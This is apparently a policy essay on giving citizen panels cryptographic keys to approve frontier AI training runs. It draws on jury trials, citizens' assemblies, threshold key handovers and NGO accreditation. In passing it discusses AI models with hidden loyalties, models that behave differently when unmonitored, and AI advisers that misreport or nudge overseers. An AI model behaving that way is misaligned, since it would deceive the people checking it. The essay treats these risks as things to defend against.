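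On 4 October 2026, Lammy's successor, Alex Norris, dropped the three-year plan. He said he had heard how strongly people felt about it, and that the government could start on the backlog sooner without it.

The rest of the bill would still reduce the role of juries. Judges would try long, technical fraud cases alone. Defendants accused of either-way offences would lose the right to insist on a jury, and magistrates could impose sentences of up to 18 months, or later two years, instead of one year. JUSTICE's *Government's Criminal Court Reforms* objects that Leveson would have removed that right only for offences with a maximum sentence of two years or less.

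The Justice Committee also doubted that the government could recruit enough magistrates for the extra cases. It called the target of 21,000 by 2029 unrealistic, since there were only about 15,000 in 2025. The ministry replied that it was on track, with 655 appointments between April and June 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*.

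The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It had passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the Lords on 1 December, but the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) page listed no final Lords reading. Peers usually pass bills that carry out a manifesto promise, but the legal blog obiterj (2026) points out that Labour's 2024 manifesto did not include these plans.

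Governments have tried repeatedly to remove juries from fraud trials. Parliament approved a power to do so in 2003, but no government brought it into force. In March 2007 peers voted by 216 to 143 to delay what New Law Journal's *Peers scupper non-jury plans* (2007) called the government's third attempt. Parliament repealed the power in 2012, but the idea has now returned. Defenders of a lay body may have to win the same argument every few years, and losing once is enough for the body to lose its role.

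Juries survived the main threat in 2026 largely because thousands of lawyers knew them well and cared about them. A new citizen panel would have no such profession to defend it. It would also cause delays, and developers could calculate how much each day cost them. A government could blame the panel whenever a rival country pulled ahead. The panel should publish how long its decisions take, so that any debate about its speed starts from those figures.

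Some MPs tried to soften the jury plans in ways that would also suit a keyholder law. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) proposes an official report on the time saved within about two years, and would have the changes expire in specified circumstances. An amendment in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 3* (2026) would have exempted defendants who had already chosen a Crown Court trial. A keyholder law should likewise let a panel finish any request it has begun to consider, because otherwise a government could abolish the panel to win a single vote.

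### From exception to routine

The Diplock courts began in an emergency, to try a list of exceptional crimes, and repeated renewals made them an ordinary part of the legal system. A smaller version later continued, for cases in which an official issued a certificate. The other places took only some of these steps.

| Regime | Who removes the jury | Does the power expire? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
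| Northern Ireland, 1973–2007 | Parliament, by listing offences | Yes, unless renewed | Lasted 34 years |
| Northern Ireland since 2007 | The chief prosecutor | Every two years, unless extended | Few cases, but eight extensions by 2023 |
| Ireland since 1972 | The government and parliament, with the chief prosecutor adding cases | Only the 2009 gang provisions | Spread from paramilitaries to gangs |
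| England, 2003 Act (tampering) | A judge | No | Rarely used |
| Hong Kong since 2020 | The justice secretary | No | Used against leading opposition figures |

England's exception to jury trial has stayed narrow even though it has no expiry date. The most likely reason is that a judge must consider ways of protecting the jury before ordering a trial without one, although England also had far less paramilitary violence than Northern Ireland.

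A compute key could follow the Northern Irish path quickly. After a rival's breakthrough, a government could declare an emergency, and a minister could certify that one military training run is too urgent to wait for the citizen panel. The government could then extend the exception to all military runs and renew it whenever chip licences come up, perhaps every three months. Within two years, developers who want to avoid the panel might seek military customers so that their runs qualify for the exception.

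Nobody who wants the run should declare the emergency. A judge could decide, but would first have to consider whether a substitute panel, a safer location or a shorter hearing would solve the problem. Each order should cover one run and limit its size.

### A back door in the law or in the chip

An override, a way around the normal signatures, can exist in law or in the hardware. A legal override might let a court order the panel to sign, or let an official sign in its place. But if the chips accept only the panel's key, the government still has to obtain that key or force the members to use it, and some may refuse or alert the press.

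A hardware override is a second set of signatures that the chips accept. It works even if every citizen on the panel is dead or in hiding, but whoever controls it can secretly bypass the panel. The manufacturer may have this power whether or not the law mentions it, since a firm that signs a chip's firmware might be able to issue a version that ignores the panel's key.

Chips could stop a government from renewing an emergency indefinitely by a vote, a limit that parliaments have struggled to keep. The designers could load the chips with, say, three single-use override permits, each for a fixed amount of computing, and require a lay signature to add more. However, a coup plotter might need only one run, so even the first permit should require approval from several independent people.

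Overrides that only stop chips are less dangerous. One judge could be allowed to put a cluster into its restricted mode for a week without asking the panel. A plotter could misuse this power to shut down rivals' clusters, so it should lapse quickly and apply equally to all large clusters.

### When nobody can overrule a veto

Poland's old parliament shows the danger of leaving out an override. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had agreed, a power called the *liberum veto*. Foreign governments and rich nobles paid deputies to use it. During the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, only one session passed any laws.

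Polish nobles could get around the veto by forming a special league called a confederation, which allowed their parliament to decide by majority. Reformers used this method to pass the constitution of 1791, which abolished the veto. But Russia and its allies had used the same method in 1773 to get parliament to approve the first partition of the country, because a single patriotic deputy could otherwise have blocked it.

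A cluster might need an override to respond to a cyberattack by training a model that finds security holes, or to fix a fault in its chips. If the lock had no override and the panel's members were unreachable or too frightened to meet, this work would have to wait.

The size of this trade-off depends on who controls the override. In the earlier example, two insiders alone left a 9 per cent yearly risk of a forced run, and adding a citizen who had an even chance of being captured halved that risk. If the same two insiders can declare an emergency and skip the citizen, the lay key no longer reduces the risk, which goes back to 9 per cent.

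Suppose the insiders can bypass the citizen only if a judge agrees, and the attacker has an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing the judge. An attacker who holds both insiders then fails only if the citizen and the judge both stay honest, so the risk is 0.09 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), or about 5.9 per cent. If a judge and an opposition leader must both agree, each with a 30 per cent chance of capture, the risk is about 4.9 per cent.

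Now suppose a real emergency comes once in 20 years and the lay key fails one time in ten. A lock with no override then has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. If the override always works when needed, the judge's version removes this risk but adds about 1.35 percentage points of yearly coup risk. It is worth having only if the disaster would be at least 2.7 times as bad as the forced run. The version with two outsiders adds about 0.4 points, so it is worth having even if the disaster would be slightly less bad than the forced run. These numbers are invented, but they support an override that needs at least two people from outside the government.

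### Who may abolish the lay key

Even strong safeguards on overriding the lay key are pointless if the government can simply remove the key. Britain's House of Lords, for example, lost its veto over most bills under the Parliament Act 1911, which left it with a power to delay them for about two years. In 1949 the Commons used that Act to cut the delay to about one year without the Lords' consent, and Britain's highest court upheld the change in 2005.

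The 1911 Act kept the Lords' full veto over any bill to postpone an election by extending a parliament beyond five years, but it did not explicitly protect that exception from repeal. The judges in 2005 disagreed about whether the Commons could first remove the exception and then postpone an election.

If the chips require a lay signature to change the list of signers, they must also require one to change that rule, a protection the 1911 Act did not spell out. Otherwise the other keyholders could remove the rule in one update and the citizens in the next.

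This could also protect a bad panel. Members who had taken bribes would refuse to abolish their own key, and so might honest members who liked the pay. After a public debate, a newly drawn panel could vote on abolition instead, with the sitting members barred from taking part. If that panel also refused, a government could still buy unlocked chips and build another cluster, but that would take time and be hard to hide.

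## Can lay keyholders judge what they are asked to sign?

A government that wanted to abolish a lay key would probably argue that ordinary people cannot understand what they are signing. Whether that is fair depends on what the panel has to decide. Before approving a training run, its members would want answers to questions like these:

| Question | Who knows the answer | Can an outsider check it? |
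|---|---|---|
| How large is the run, and which chips will it use? | The developer | Yes, because the chips can enforce the permit's limits |
| Who will be able to use or alter the model? | The developer and its customer | Partly, from access records and staff testimony |
| Does the model that helps to build it have a hidden loyalty? | Perhaps a few insiders | Only through an audit, which could miss it |
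| What dangerous things will the new model be able to do? | Nobody yet | Partly, by testing earlier models |
| What would a delay cost? | The developer | Partly, by asking rivals and economists |

A deployment request is easier to judge in one way, because testers can examine the finished model. The panel would usually have weeks to decide on either kind of request, but it might have to answer within a day for a security fix and within minutes if a cluster is behaving strangely.

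Very few keyholders could answer these questions alone. A minister with a key would also depend on auditors and staff, and would have to judge whether they were honest and had looked hard enough, much as jurors judge witnesses.

### How good are jurors?

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, asked American judges how they would have decided cases tried by juries. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of 3,576 trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the exercise with just over 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington. The judges gave their own verdicts before hearing the jury's, and the two agreed 75 per cent of the time.

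Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that juries disagreed with judges more often in complicated cases. More disagreement in those cases would have suggested that juries struggled to understand them. In most disagreements, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, apparently because juries wanted stronger proof. That would be a useful habit in a keyholder, provided the developer has to prove its case.

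Judges and juries would often agree by chance, because both convict most defendants. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) puts this chance agreement at 62 per cent, so agreement of 75 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. The paper also estimates how often the juries were right. If judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Excluding hung juries, the agreement rate was 77 per cent, which gives a p of about 87 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because a lying witness can fool both judge and jury.

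With stronger assumptions, Spencer estimates that these juries convicted 25 per cent of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14 per cent of the guilty. The judges seem to have been slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was within the margin of error, and they would have convicted a larger share of the innocent. So the jurors did about as well as trained professionals who heard the same evidence, though neither group did especially well.

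A safety report on an AI model may be more like DNA evidence than eyewitness testimony. For *Science in the Jury Box*, 480 people from a jury pool watched a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA evidence. They understood the science moderately well, and better after deliberating. The prosecution's test would rule out 99.98 per cent of people, so about ten people in a city of 50,000 would still match. A careless juror might mistake the percentage for the chance of guilt. Some jurors made mistakes of this kind, but *Science in the Jury Box* reports that the percentage did not overwhelm the group and that errors in the defendant's favour were more common.

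Keyholders would face the same problem when reading an audit. Suppose an audit catches 90 per cent of hidden loyalties and never raises a false alarm. If one model in 100 has a hidden loyalty, a model that passes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having one. If there was an even chance before the audit that insiders had given the model a hidden loyalty, the chance after a pass is still about 9 per cent. A panel would need someone to explain why the same audit result can leave such different risks.

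Jurors can also trust an expert for the wrong reasons. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, describes an experiment in which a forensic scientist's experience appeared to influence jurors more than whether anyone had scientifically validated the method. A panel might similarly accept a weak safety test because a famous researcher vouched for it.

People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, which summarises nearly 70 studies, finds that these assemblies reliably increase their members' knowledge. But members learn mostly from the people the organisers invite.

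### Who briefs the panel?

In 2019 the French government asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. Over nine months this Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), an account by thirty researchers who observed the convention, shows how many decisions other people made for the citizens.

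The prime minister nominated the two chairs of the committee that ran the convention, and the chairs appointed 13 other members. The committee divided the work into five topics that left out most questions about energy supply, including nuclear power. It invited the expert witnesses, and several times nobody followed up when citizens asked for a particular witness. Experts on the same subject took turns to speak but could not challenge each other's evidence. Some advisers pushed their own measures, and one of the chairs spoke as an expert.

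The citizens received rough estimates of each measure's effect, on a scale from low to high, a few days before the final votes, and learned the voting rules only a few hours before. They voted on 44 blocks of measures and approved all but one, usually by at least 85 per cent. Giraudet and colleagues think this format inflated the majorities, because nobody could reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. A developer could similarly try to get a risky training run approved by putting it in the same request as an urgent security upgrade, so each request to a citizen panel should cover a single action.

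Even so, Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the citizens kept control of their proposals. Of 63 members surveyed in the final session, only 16 said the legal and technical advisers had proposed measures that the citizens hadn't thought of. The clearest sign of independence was the members' turn against a higher carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members surveyed supported raising the tax. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists, and the convention never returned to the subject. By the end, 57 per cent of those voting favoured waiting five years before discussing any increase. The members defied the experts, but a few loud ones may have swayed the rest.

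The observers' verdict may also be a little generous, since their co-authors include Landemore, a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies. The council that hosted the convention was at risk of being replaced at the time, and the citizens' report, though its subject was climate change, recommended giving that council a larger role in public participation.

Evidence from citizens' assemblies is mixed. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy* analyses more than 380,000 words spoken at the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 and finds that expert testimony shaped later discussion without dominating it. Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* reviews 92 studies and concludes that experts do influence what citizens recommend, but that this becomes a problem mainly when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the organisers choose experts from a narrow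 range or without explaining why.

A compute panel would always deal with technical questions, often with little time. It could at least publish how it chose its experts, which seems to be rare. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini publics* (2022) looked at citizen deliberations on climate change and found no detailed public account of how any of them chose its experts.

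### Does a veto need less knowledge?

Under the August 2026 argument mentioned earlier, assemblies would set values and emergency limits in advance and review conduct afterwards, while specialists diagnose incidents and officials respond to emergencies. Signing a permit is a different task, in which a panel applies a standard to one request. An assembly could have set that standard months earlier. This is easier than diagnosing an incident, because the panel doesn't have to discover what is wrong with a model. The panel can refuse if the developer has not shown that the request meets the standard.

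A yes-or-no question can still be very hard. Bagg points out that members of a randomly chosen chamber that only approved or rejected laws would have to understand how each law fitted in with all the others. By contrast, he thinks citizens could learn to apply precise criteria to a single decision in days rather than years. (Frazier's council, which would choose values for AI models, would train for three months.) On this view, keeping the question narrow matters more than limiting the panel to a veto.

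But if the criteria are precise enough, the panel may have nothing left to do. Software can check that an approved auditor has signed a report and that the run is within its size limit. Citizens would be useful when the paperwork is complete but something still looks wrong, for example if the developer gave the auditor only two days or an engineer keeps avoiding a question. The standard should therefore let them refuse to sign because an answer was evasive, but not because they dislike AI.

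The value of the panel's veto depends heavily on its skill. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 9 per cent yearly chance of capturing both insiders, and the insiders approved about 10.8 of 12 harmless requests a year. An honest panel that understands nothing and refuses one request in ten at random would lower the yearly risk of a forced run by 0.9 percentage points and block about 1.1 harmless runs a year. That is worthwhile only if a forced run does more than about 120 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, however often the panel refuses.

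If the panel is as accurate as the juries in Spencer's estimates, it refuses 75 per cent of dangerous requests and 14 per cent of harmless ones. It then lowers the risk by 6.75 points and blocks about 1.5 harmless runs, so the ratio drops to about 22. A real panel might do worse, because plotters would try hard to make a dangerous request look ordinary.

### Better briefings

Bagg proposes that openly partisan advocates on each side provide most of the information, so that nobody could pass off a private interest as neutral advice. For a compute permit, the developer could argue in favour, and a public advocate funded by a fee on all applications could argue against it.

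Experiments on jurors suggest that cross-examination and opposing experts may help lay keyholders less than one would hope. According to *Expert Evidence*, on the psychologist Margaret Kovera's website, cross-examination does not seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed research. An opposing expert seems to make them more sceptical of expert evidence in general, partly because they assume that experts say what they are paid to say. A panel that reacted this way would refuse sound requests along with dangerous ones, much as a panel that refused at random would.

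To reduce the confusion, the opposing experts could meet first and write down where they agree and why they differ, as English civil courts can order experts to do. The panel could then concentrate on a few real disputes. For example, if the experts agreed that an audit had covered half of the model's training data, members would only have to decide whether that was enough.

The panel should also have a legal right to call witnesses, including the developer's own engineers. In France the citizens could ask for particular experts but could not insist. But newcomers may not know whom to call, so they would need staff to advise them.

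Staff who work for the developer or a ministry would have conflicts of interest, so the panel should be able to hire and dismiss its own. Even then, experienced staff could easily end up leading inexperienced panel members. They would have less influence if one team prepared the file and a separate team checked it for omissions.

The simplest protection is to refuse a request automatically whenever the developer withholds something the rules require. Members need no technical training to see that an audit report is missing its appendix. A developer might respond by sending far more than members can read. The French convention's website collected about 3,400 public contributions, but the citizens left them largely unused, mainly because they already had too much to read. The rules could limit the length of a request and require its first page to list the known risks. A permit should also lapse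 if the developer turns out to have left a known risk off the list.

### AI advisers and their suppliers

An AI adviser could read thousands of pages and answer questions at any hour. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks such tools could narrow the gap between experts and ordinary participants by explaining technical documents in plain language, checking facts and adjusting the level of detail for each reader.

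According to the same article, AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreements and lose unusual views, and they can sound reasonable while misreporting what people said. Weinberg is writing mainly about public consultations, where this may silence a minority. If one of 20 auditors reviewing a permit request noticed that a model behaved differently when there were no signs of monitoring, a summary for keyholders could accurately report the other 19 auditors' views but leave out the only reason to refuse.

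If an adviser speaks to panel members privately and tailors its explanations to each one, they may arrive at the meeting with different facts. It could also nudge each of them towards approval in a different way, and nobody would notice the pattern without comparing the conversations. The panel should therefore keep a shared record of every question and answer.

Weinberg notes that a few private companies, mainly large AI laboratories and civic technology firms, control the systems these tools depend on. Public bodies generally lack the staff to audit these systems, and no international standard exists for certifying them. For a compute panel, the company supplying the model might be the applicant, or a competitor that would benefit from a refusal.

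The panel could instead run a model with publicly available weights on its own machines. This would keep its questions private and stop the supplier from changing the model halfway through a case. But it would not remove a loyalty that somebody already trained into the model, which is one of the dangers the panel exists to catch. An AI adviser therefore seems safest as a search tool that points members to passages in the original documents. It should not recommend how to vote, and a human who has read the file should check for anything it missed.

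Organisers could test all these arrangements before giving anyone a real key. They could write realistic requests, plant faults in some, such as an auditor secretly on the developer's payroll, and see how often panels noticed. If ten panels each judged ten faulty requests, the 100 decisions should be enough to distinguish panels that catch three-quarters of the faults from panels that catch half. Some panels could have opposing advocates and others an AI adviser, and a group of officials could judge the same files for comparison. The test would cover only faults its designers had thought of, and a real plotter might find one that is harder to spot.

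## How long should a citizen hold a key, and how is it passed on?

The main argument for long terms is that a citizen who has judged ten requests will probably spot an odd one sooner than one who has judged none. But a long term gives an attacker more time to find and corrupt members, and gives members time to grow loyal to the people who brief them. Short terms limit both dangers but leave members more dependent on permanent staff.

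### Terms in practice

Athens kept terms very short. Members of its council of 500, which prepared business for the popular assembly, served for a year and could serve at most twice in their lives. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, written in Aristotle's school, describes a chairman who held the keys to the temples where the city stored its money and records. A lottery picked a new chairman every day, and no one could hold the post twice. This made it hardly possible to bribe him in advance, but a day would be far too short for a keyholder who had to study a training request.

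German-speaking Belgium (Ostbelgien), which has about 77,000 people, has a permanent Citizens' Council that picks topics for temporary citizens' assemblies and follows up their recommendations. *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019) reproduces the decree that created it. The council has 24 members, who originally served for 18 months, with a third of them leaving every six months. OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, says the aim was to avoid the long terms of a parliament and give more people a turn. Only people who have sat in one of the assemblies can join the council. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), this rule is meant to ensure that members have experience.

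Even these members depended heavily on the permanent secretary, a parliamentary employee who supports the council. In *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues observed the council as it followed up on its first two assemblies. The decree did not explain how to follow up between parliamentary sessions, so the secretary suggested the methods. Members felt overwhelmed, and some resigned after meeting an official they found unprepared. The length of the term was not the only problem, because the pandemic had pushed the two follow-ups together.

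*The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that good habits of deliberation were slowly forming after five years. By then the parliament had tied council terms to the assemblies, according to Pesch, a reporter for the Belgian broadcaster BRF. If a third of the members leave after each assembly and assemblies happen about once a year, a full term now lasts around three years, twice the original length.

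The secretary also works for the parliament whose response the council is monitoring, which is a conflict of interest. A compute panel could avoid this by hiring its own staff. It should also give them fixed terms, perhaps of four years, so that no staff member serves many panels in a row.

Paris replaces all 100 members of its citizens' assembly at once. The first group served for about 16 months, until March 2023, and later groups for about a year, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*. Ville de Paris' *Compte-rendu Séance plénière du 11 mars 2023* (2023), the minutes of the first group's closing meeting, lists only 31 members as present. The absent members may have been busy that day, but a panel of twelve with the same turnout would have about four people attending.

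The second Paris group finished in July 2024 and the third started on 19 September. A gap like that does little harm to an advisory body, but on a compute panel it would leave nobody able to sign for about two months, and some three-month licences would lapse. Still, the third group showed how quickly newcomers can get to work. Its members recall choosing the subject of their main project at their second full meeting, eight days after the group began (Assemblée citoyenne de Paris, 2025). They then heard 44 experts and drafted a resolution with 20 measures, which the city council adopted.

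American federal grand juries can sit for up to 18 months, and a court can usually extend the term by six more. All the jurors leave together, while the prosecutors stay. A juror near the end of a term may have heard dozens of cases from the same few lawyers. There seems to be little research on whether this makes jurors more sceptical or more trusting.

### Three out, three in

A panel of twelve could replace three members every four months. In the table, each letter stands for a group of three.

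| Month | Group leaving | Group joining | Experience of the nine who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A, B, C and D | None |
| 4 | A | E | 4 months |
| 8 | B | F | 4 or 8 months |
| 12 | C | G | 4, 8 or 12 months |
| 16 | D | H | 4, 8 or 12 months |
| 20 | E | I | 4, 8 or 12 months |

Everyone from group D onwards serves sixteen months, long enough to see about five renewals of a three-month licence. Groups A, B and C have to leave early to start the rotation. Ostbelgien faced the same problem with its first council and decided that the six members appointed by political parties would leave first.

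If signing requires nine votes, the nine keyholders who stay could approve a request on the day of a change only if they all agreed, so newcomers should train before they take their seats. Replacing all twelve at once every sixteen months would also require nine recruits a year, but it would regularly leave the key with twelve beginners, and a developer with a doubtful request could wait until then to submit it.

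Staggering also makes it harder for an attacker to choose a good moment. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2 per cent chance each month of capturing each serving member, and keeps each captured member until that member leaves. Four captured members can block a permit. Once the rotation is running, the attacker's chances just before each change are as follows.

| Months since the last full replacement | Chance of holding four or more, all replaced together | Chance of holding four or more, three replaced every four months |
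|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 8 | 9% | 15% |
| 12 | 25% | 15% |
| 16 | 43% | 15% |

The average is about 20 per cent with full replacement and 15 per cent with staggering. The difference is much larger for an attacker who can wait until month 16.

Full replacement has the advantage of clearing out bad habits. On a staggered panel, newcomers learn from existing members, some of whom may be corrupt or may have stopped asking questions. Quotas can also make the draw more predictable when only three people are replaced at a time. If the departing members include the panel's only two pensioners, an attacker will know that the next draw will favour pensioners and can start looking for them. Quotas for such small draws should therefore be loose.

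### After the term

A bribe can also come after the term ends, for example as a well-paid job. The prospect of a second term would similarly tempt members if anyone had the power to grant it. A lottery mostly removes that power, but a ban on second terms has little downside and stops a rigged draw from returning the same ally. Former members could still help train newcomers by playing the developer in practice cases.

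In the United States, an official who handled a large government contract may not take pay from the contractor for a year afterwards. A keyholder law could similarly ban members, for perhaps two years, from accepting jobs, gifts or shares from any company whose requests they had judged. This would not affect most nurses, but a software engineer might be barred from the best employers in the field and should be able to claim compensation.

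The ban wouldn't cover a job offered to a member's son, or a job promised to the member for after the ban ends. Still, a promise of future payment is a weak bribe, because the member can't sue if the developer breaks it.

Shorter terms create more former members to watch. With sixteen-month terms, nine people leave each year, so about 18 would be under a two-year ban at any time. With four-month terms, there would be 72.

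### Handing over the key

The chips could store one public key for the whole panel, and each member's device could hold a share of the matching private key. When a member votes to sign, their device produces a partial signature. Any nine of these combine into a valid signature without anyone having to assemble the private key.

The shares come from a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In a simplified version, there are three members, and any two can sign. The secret is 5, and the shares are points on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 2x. The three members hold the points (1, 7), (2, 9) and (3, 11). Any two points determine the line, but one point alone gives no information about where the line crosses the axis. A nine-of-twelve key uses a curve that takes nine points to determine.

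Suppose the first two members now pass the key to three new people. *Pivot* (2026), a paper on a related kind of shared key, describes a handover that works like this:

1. Each old member multiplies their share by a weight that depends only on who is taking part. Here the weights are 2 and −1, giving 14 and −9, which would add up to 5.
2. Each of them hides that number in a new random line, such as 14 + 3x and −9 + x.
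3. They send each new member the heights of both lines at that member's position. The first receives 17 and −8, the second 20 and −7, and the third 23 and −6.
4. Each new member adds the two numbers. The new shares are 9, 13 and 17, which lie on the line y = 5 + 4x.

The new line still crosses the axis at 5, so the public key on the chips stays the same, and nobody had to reveal the secret by adding 14 to −9. Real devices use very large numbers and also prove that each old member started from the correct share. Without that proof, one dishonest member could change the secret, and the new panel's signatures would no longer open the lock.

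Drand, a network that publishes random numbers, already passes on its key in this way. Its whole membership can change while the public key stays the same, according to drand's *Security Model*. Each handover used to involve phone calls at odd hours, which drand's *Announcing Randamu* promised to end. Members of a citizen panel could do the handover in person at their first meeting together.

Drand's handover works only if enough old members take part to meet the signing threshold. On a panel of twelve where nine must sign, this is a strong reason to stagger members' terms. If all twelve were replaced at once, any four could refuse to cooperate, and the new panel would have no key. When only three are replaced at a time, the nine who stay can complete the handover without them.

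The same nine members could also pass the key to friends who had not been chosen by lottery. The chips could not detect this, because the public key would not change. Members' devices should therefore not start a handover until an independent court has issued a certificate naming the new members.

### If departing members keep their shares

An old share cannot be combined with new ones to recover the secret. In the toy example, combining the first old share, 7, with the second new share, 13, gives 2 × 7 − 13 = 1, the wrong secret. But two former members who pool their old shares, 7 and 9, still get 2 × 7 − 9 = 5. The secret never changed, so the chips would accept their signature.

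The method is safe only if members delete their old shares. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a design for handing secrets between changing groups, assumes that they do, and that an attacker never gathers enough shares within one period to rebuild the secret. All twelve panel members should receive new shares every four months, including the nine who stay. The key then stays safe as long as at least four of the twelve members from each period delete their old shares.

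An attacker can try again with every past period, and former members have less protection than serving ones, so this is harder to achieve than it seems. If each of the twelve members had an even chance of secretly keeping a share, nine or more would do so in about 7 per cent of periods, and there are three periods a year. Devices that automatically delete old shares and prevent copying would help a great deal.

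The scheme could also replace the public key itself every two years or so, which would make all earlier shares useless. Every chip would need an update approved by the other keyholders, and a cluster that missed the update would go on accepting the old key. Another option is to give each member a separate key and list all twelve public keys on the chips. Removing a key from the list would cancel it permanently, but the chips would need an update every four months, and the signatures would show how each member had voted.

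### The election that cryptographers could not count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election for seven leadership posts. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the count required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire to read people's votes. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. The association had to void the election, Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Members had already had a month to vote and then had to vote again, according to heise online's *WTF*.

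Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. Turner reported for the technology site Digit that the association also announced clearer written procedures for trustees and a new rule that any two of the three could decrypt the votes. If each trustee has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a key, the votes would be unreadable about 14 per cent of the time under the old rule, which required all three keys, and about 0.7 per cent of the time under the new one. However, the new rule also lets two dishonest trustees read the votes without the third.

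These trustees were experts guarding a key for a few weeks. Citizens would have to keep theirs for sixteen months, and some would surely lose a device or forget a password. If each member had the same 5 per cent chance of losing a share, a panel of twelve that needed nine shares would lose its key about 0.2 per cent of the time. Regular handovers would reduce this risk further, because any nine members who still have their shares can issue a full new set. Members who report a lost share at once should face no penalty, because a member who hides the loss out of embarrassment leaves the panel closer to losing its key than the others realise.

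## Which civil-society groups would qualify, and who decides?

A citizen panel has to teach newcomers every few months, while an organisation's permanent staff can remember how earlier developers tried to mislead them. An organisation also has a public record by which outsiders can judge its independence. But it has a cause, donors and a payroll to protect, and no mandate from the public. The founders of most organisations appointed themselves, whereas choosing panel members by lottery at least gives everyone the same chance of serving.

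Few civil-society organisations work on AI policy yet. CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil-society groups, surveyed organisations for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*. Only 17 per cent of respondents said their organisation tried to influence the development, use or regulation of AI, and nearly half said theirs did no such work. The obstacles included a lack of money and trained staff. One Nigerian respondent said the country lacked experts who could audit AI systems, so campaigners could not credibly challenge the people using them. For more than a handful of groups to be eligible, a keyholder scheme would probably have to pay for their technical staff.

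### What each kind of group would bring

| Type of group | Whose interests it brings | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights groups | People a government might spy on or repress | Patients and others who would benefit from a new model |
| Consumer bodies | People who buy and use AI products | People harmed by systems they never chose to use |
| Trade unions | Workers, especially members | The unemployed and non-members |
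| Religious bodies | Large congregations | Non-believers and dissenters |
| Professional societies | Engineers, doctors or lawyers | Everyone outside the profession |
| AI safety groups | People worried about catastrophic risks | The costs of delay |
| Independent evaluators | Anyone who needs reliable facts about a model | Harms that technical tests do not measure |

Unions have an unusually direct interest in stopping a coup, since a dictator with obedient AI would no longer need their members' cooperation. But a union with members who work in data centres might sign a doubtful permit to protect those members' jobs.

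Human-rights groups have the most practice at defying governments, but many would need help to understand a technical audit. AI safety groups could understand one, but some oppose all frontier training. The entry rules could therefore require applicants to describe a training request they would sign. The rules should not test open-mindedness any further, because a government could easily use a broader test to exclude groups it considers disloyal.

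### Nineteen governments at the door

The United Nations already screens civil-society groups through its Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, which has 19 member states. According to the United Nations' *Committee on NGOs Recommends Nine Organizations for Consultative Status* (2010), the committee reviews each applicant's mandate, governance and finances, then recommends which groups should get consultative status. This status lets a group attend meetings of the Economic and Social Council and circulate statements there. Even though the group gets no vote, the states it might criticise still decide whether to admit it.

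The UN committee that reviews NGOs' applications for consultative status rarely has to reject anyone, because a member state can postpone a decision to a later session by asking the applicant another question. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years while India kept asking questions. The Economic and Social Council granted it status in 2022.

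The United Nations Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations began the session that closed in June 2026 with 102 new applications and 361 left over from earlier sessions, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's opening remarks. It recommended 90 groups, deferred 322 and closed 49 files because the applicants had not answered questions in time (United Nations closing transcript, 2026). The success rate was 19 per cent, compared with the 22 per cent implied by the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024).

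Deferred applicants fare much worse than the overall rate suggests. fundsforNGOs' *UN NGO Committee Approves Just 5% of Deferred Consultative Status Applications* (2026) describes a record low. Five per cent of the 361 deferred applications is about 18, which would leave about 72 approvals among the 102 new applicants. Groups therefore seem to get in quickly unless a state objects, in which case they can wait for years. If a deferred group had a 5 per cent chance of approval at each of two sessions a year, it would have about a 74 per cent chance of still waiting after three years.

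Accepted groups can lose their status too. In February 2026 committee members moved to strip two organisations of theirs. *UN NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups* (2026) calls the process arbitrary. At the June meeting Israel's delegate complained of politicisation and of bias against Jewish and Israeli groups. Critics call the body the "anti-NGO Committee", according to CIVICUS's *The NGO Committee must be reformed*, but states that benefit from the present system resist changing it.

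The body that approves keyholders should have to accept each applicant or publish its reasons for refusing. A law could give it 90 days to do so and send the application to a court if it missed the deadline. Automatic acceptance after 90 days would be simpler, but applicants could then win approval by submitting more paperwork than the body could review in time.

### Groups that answer to a government

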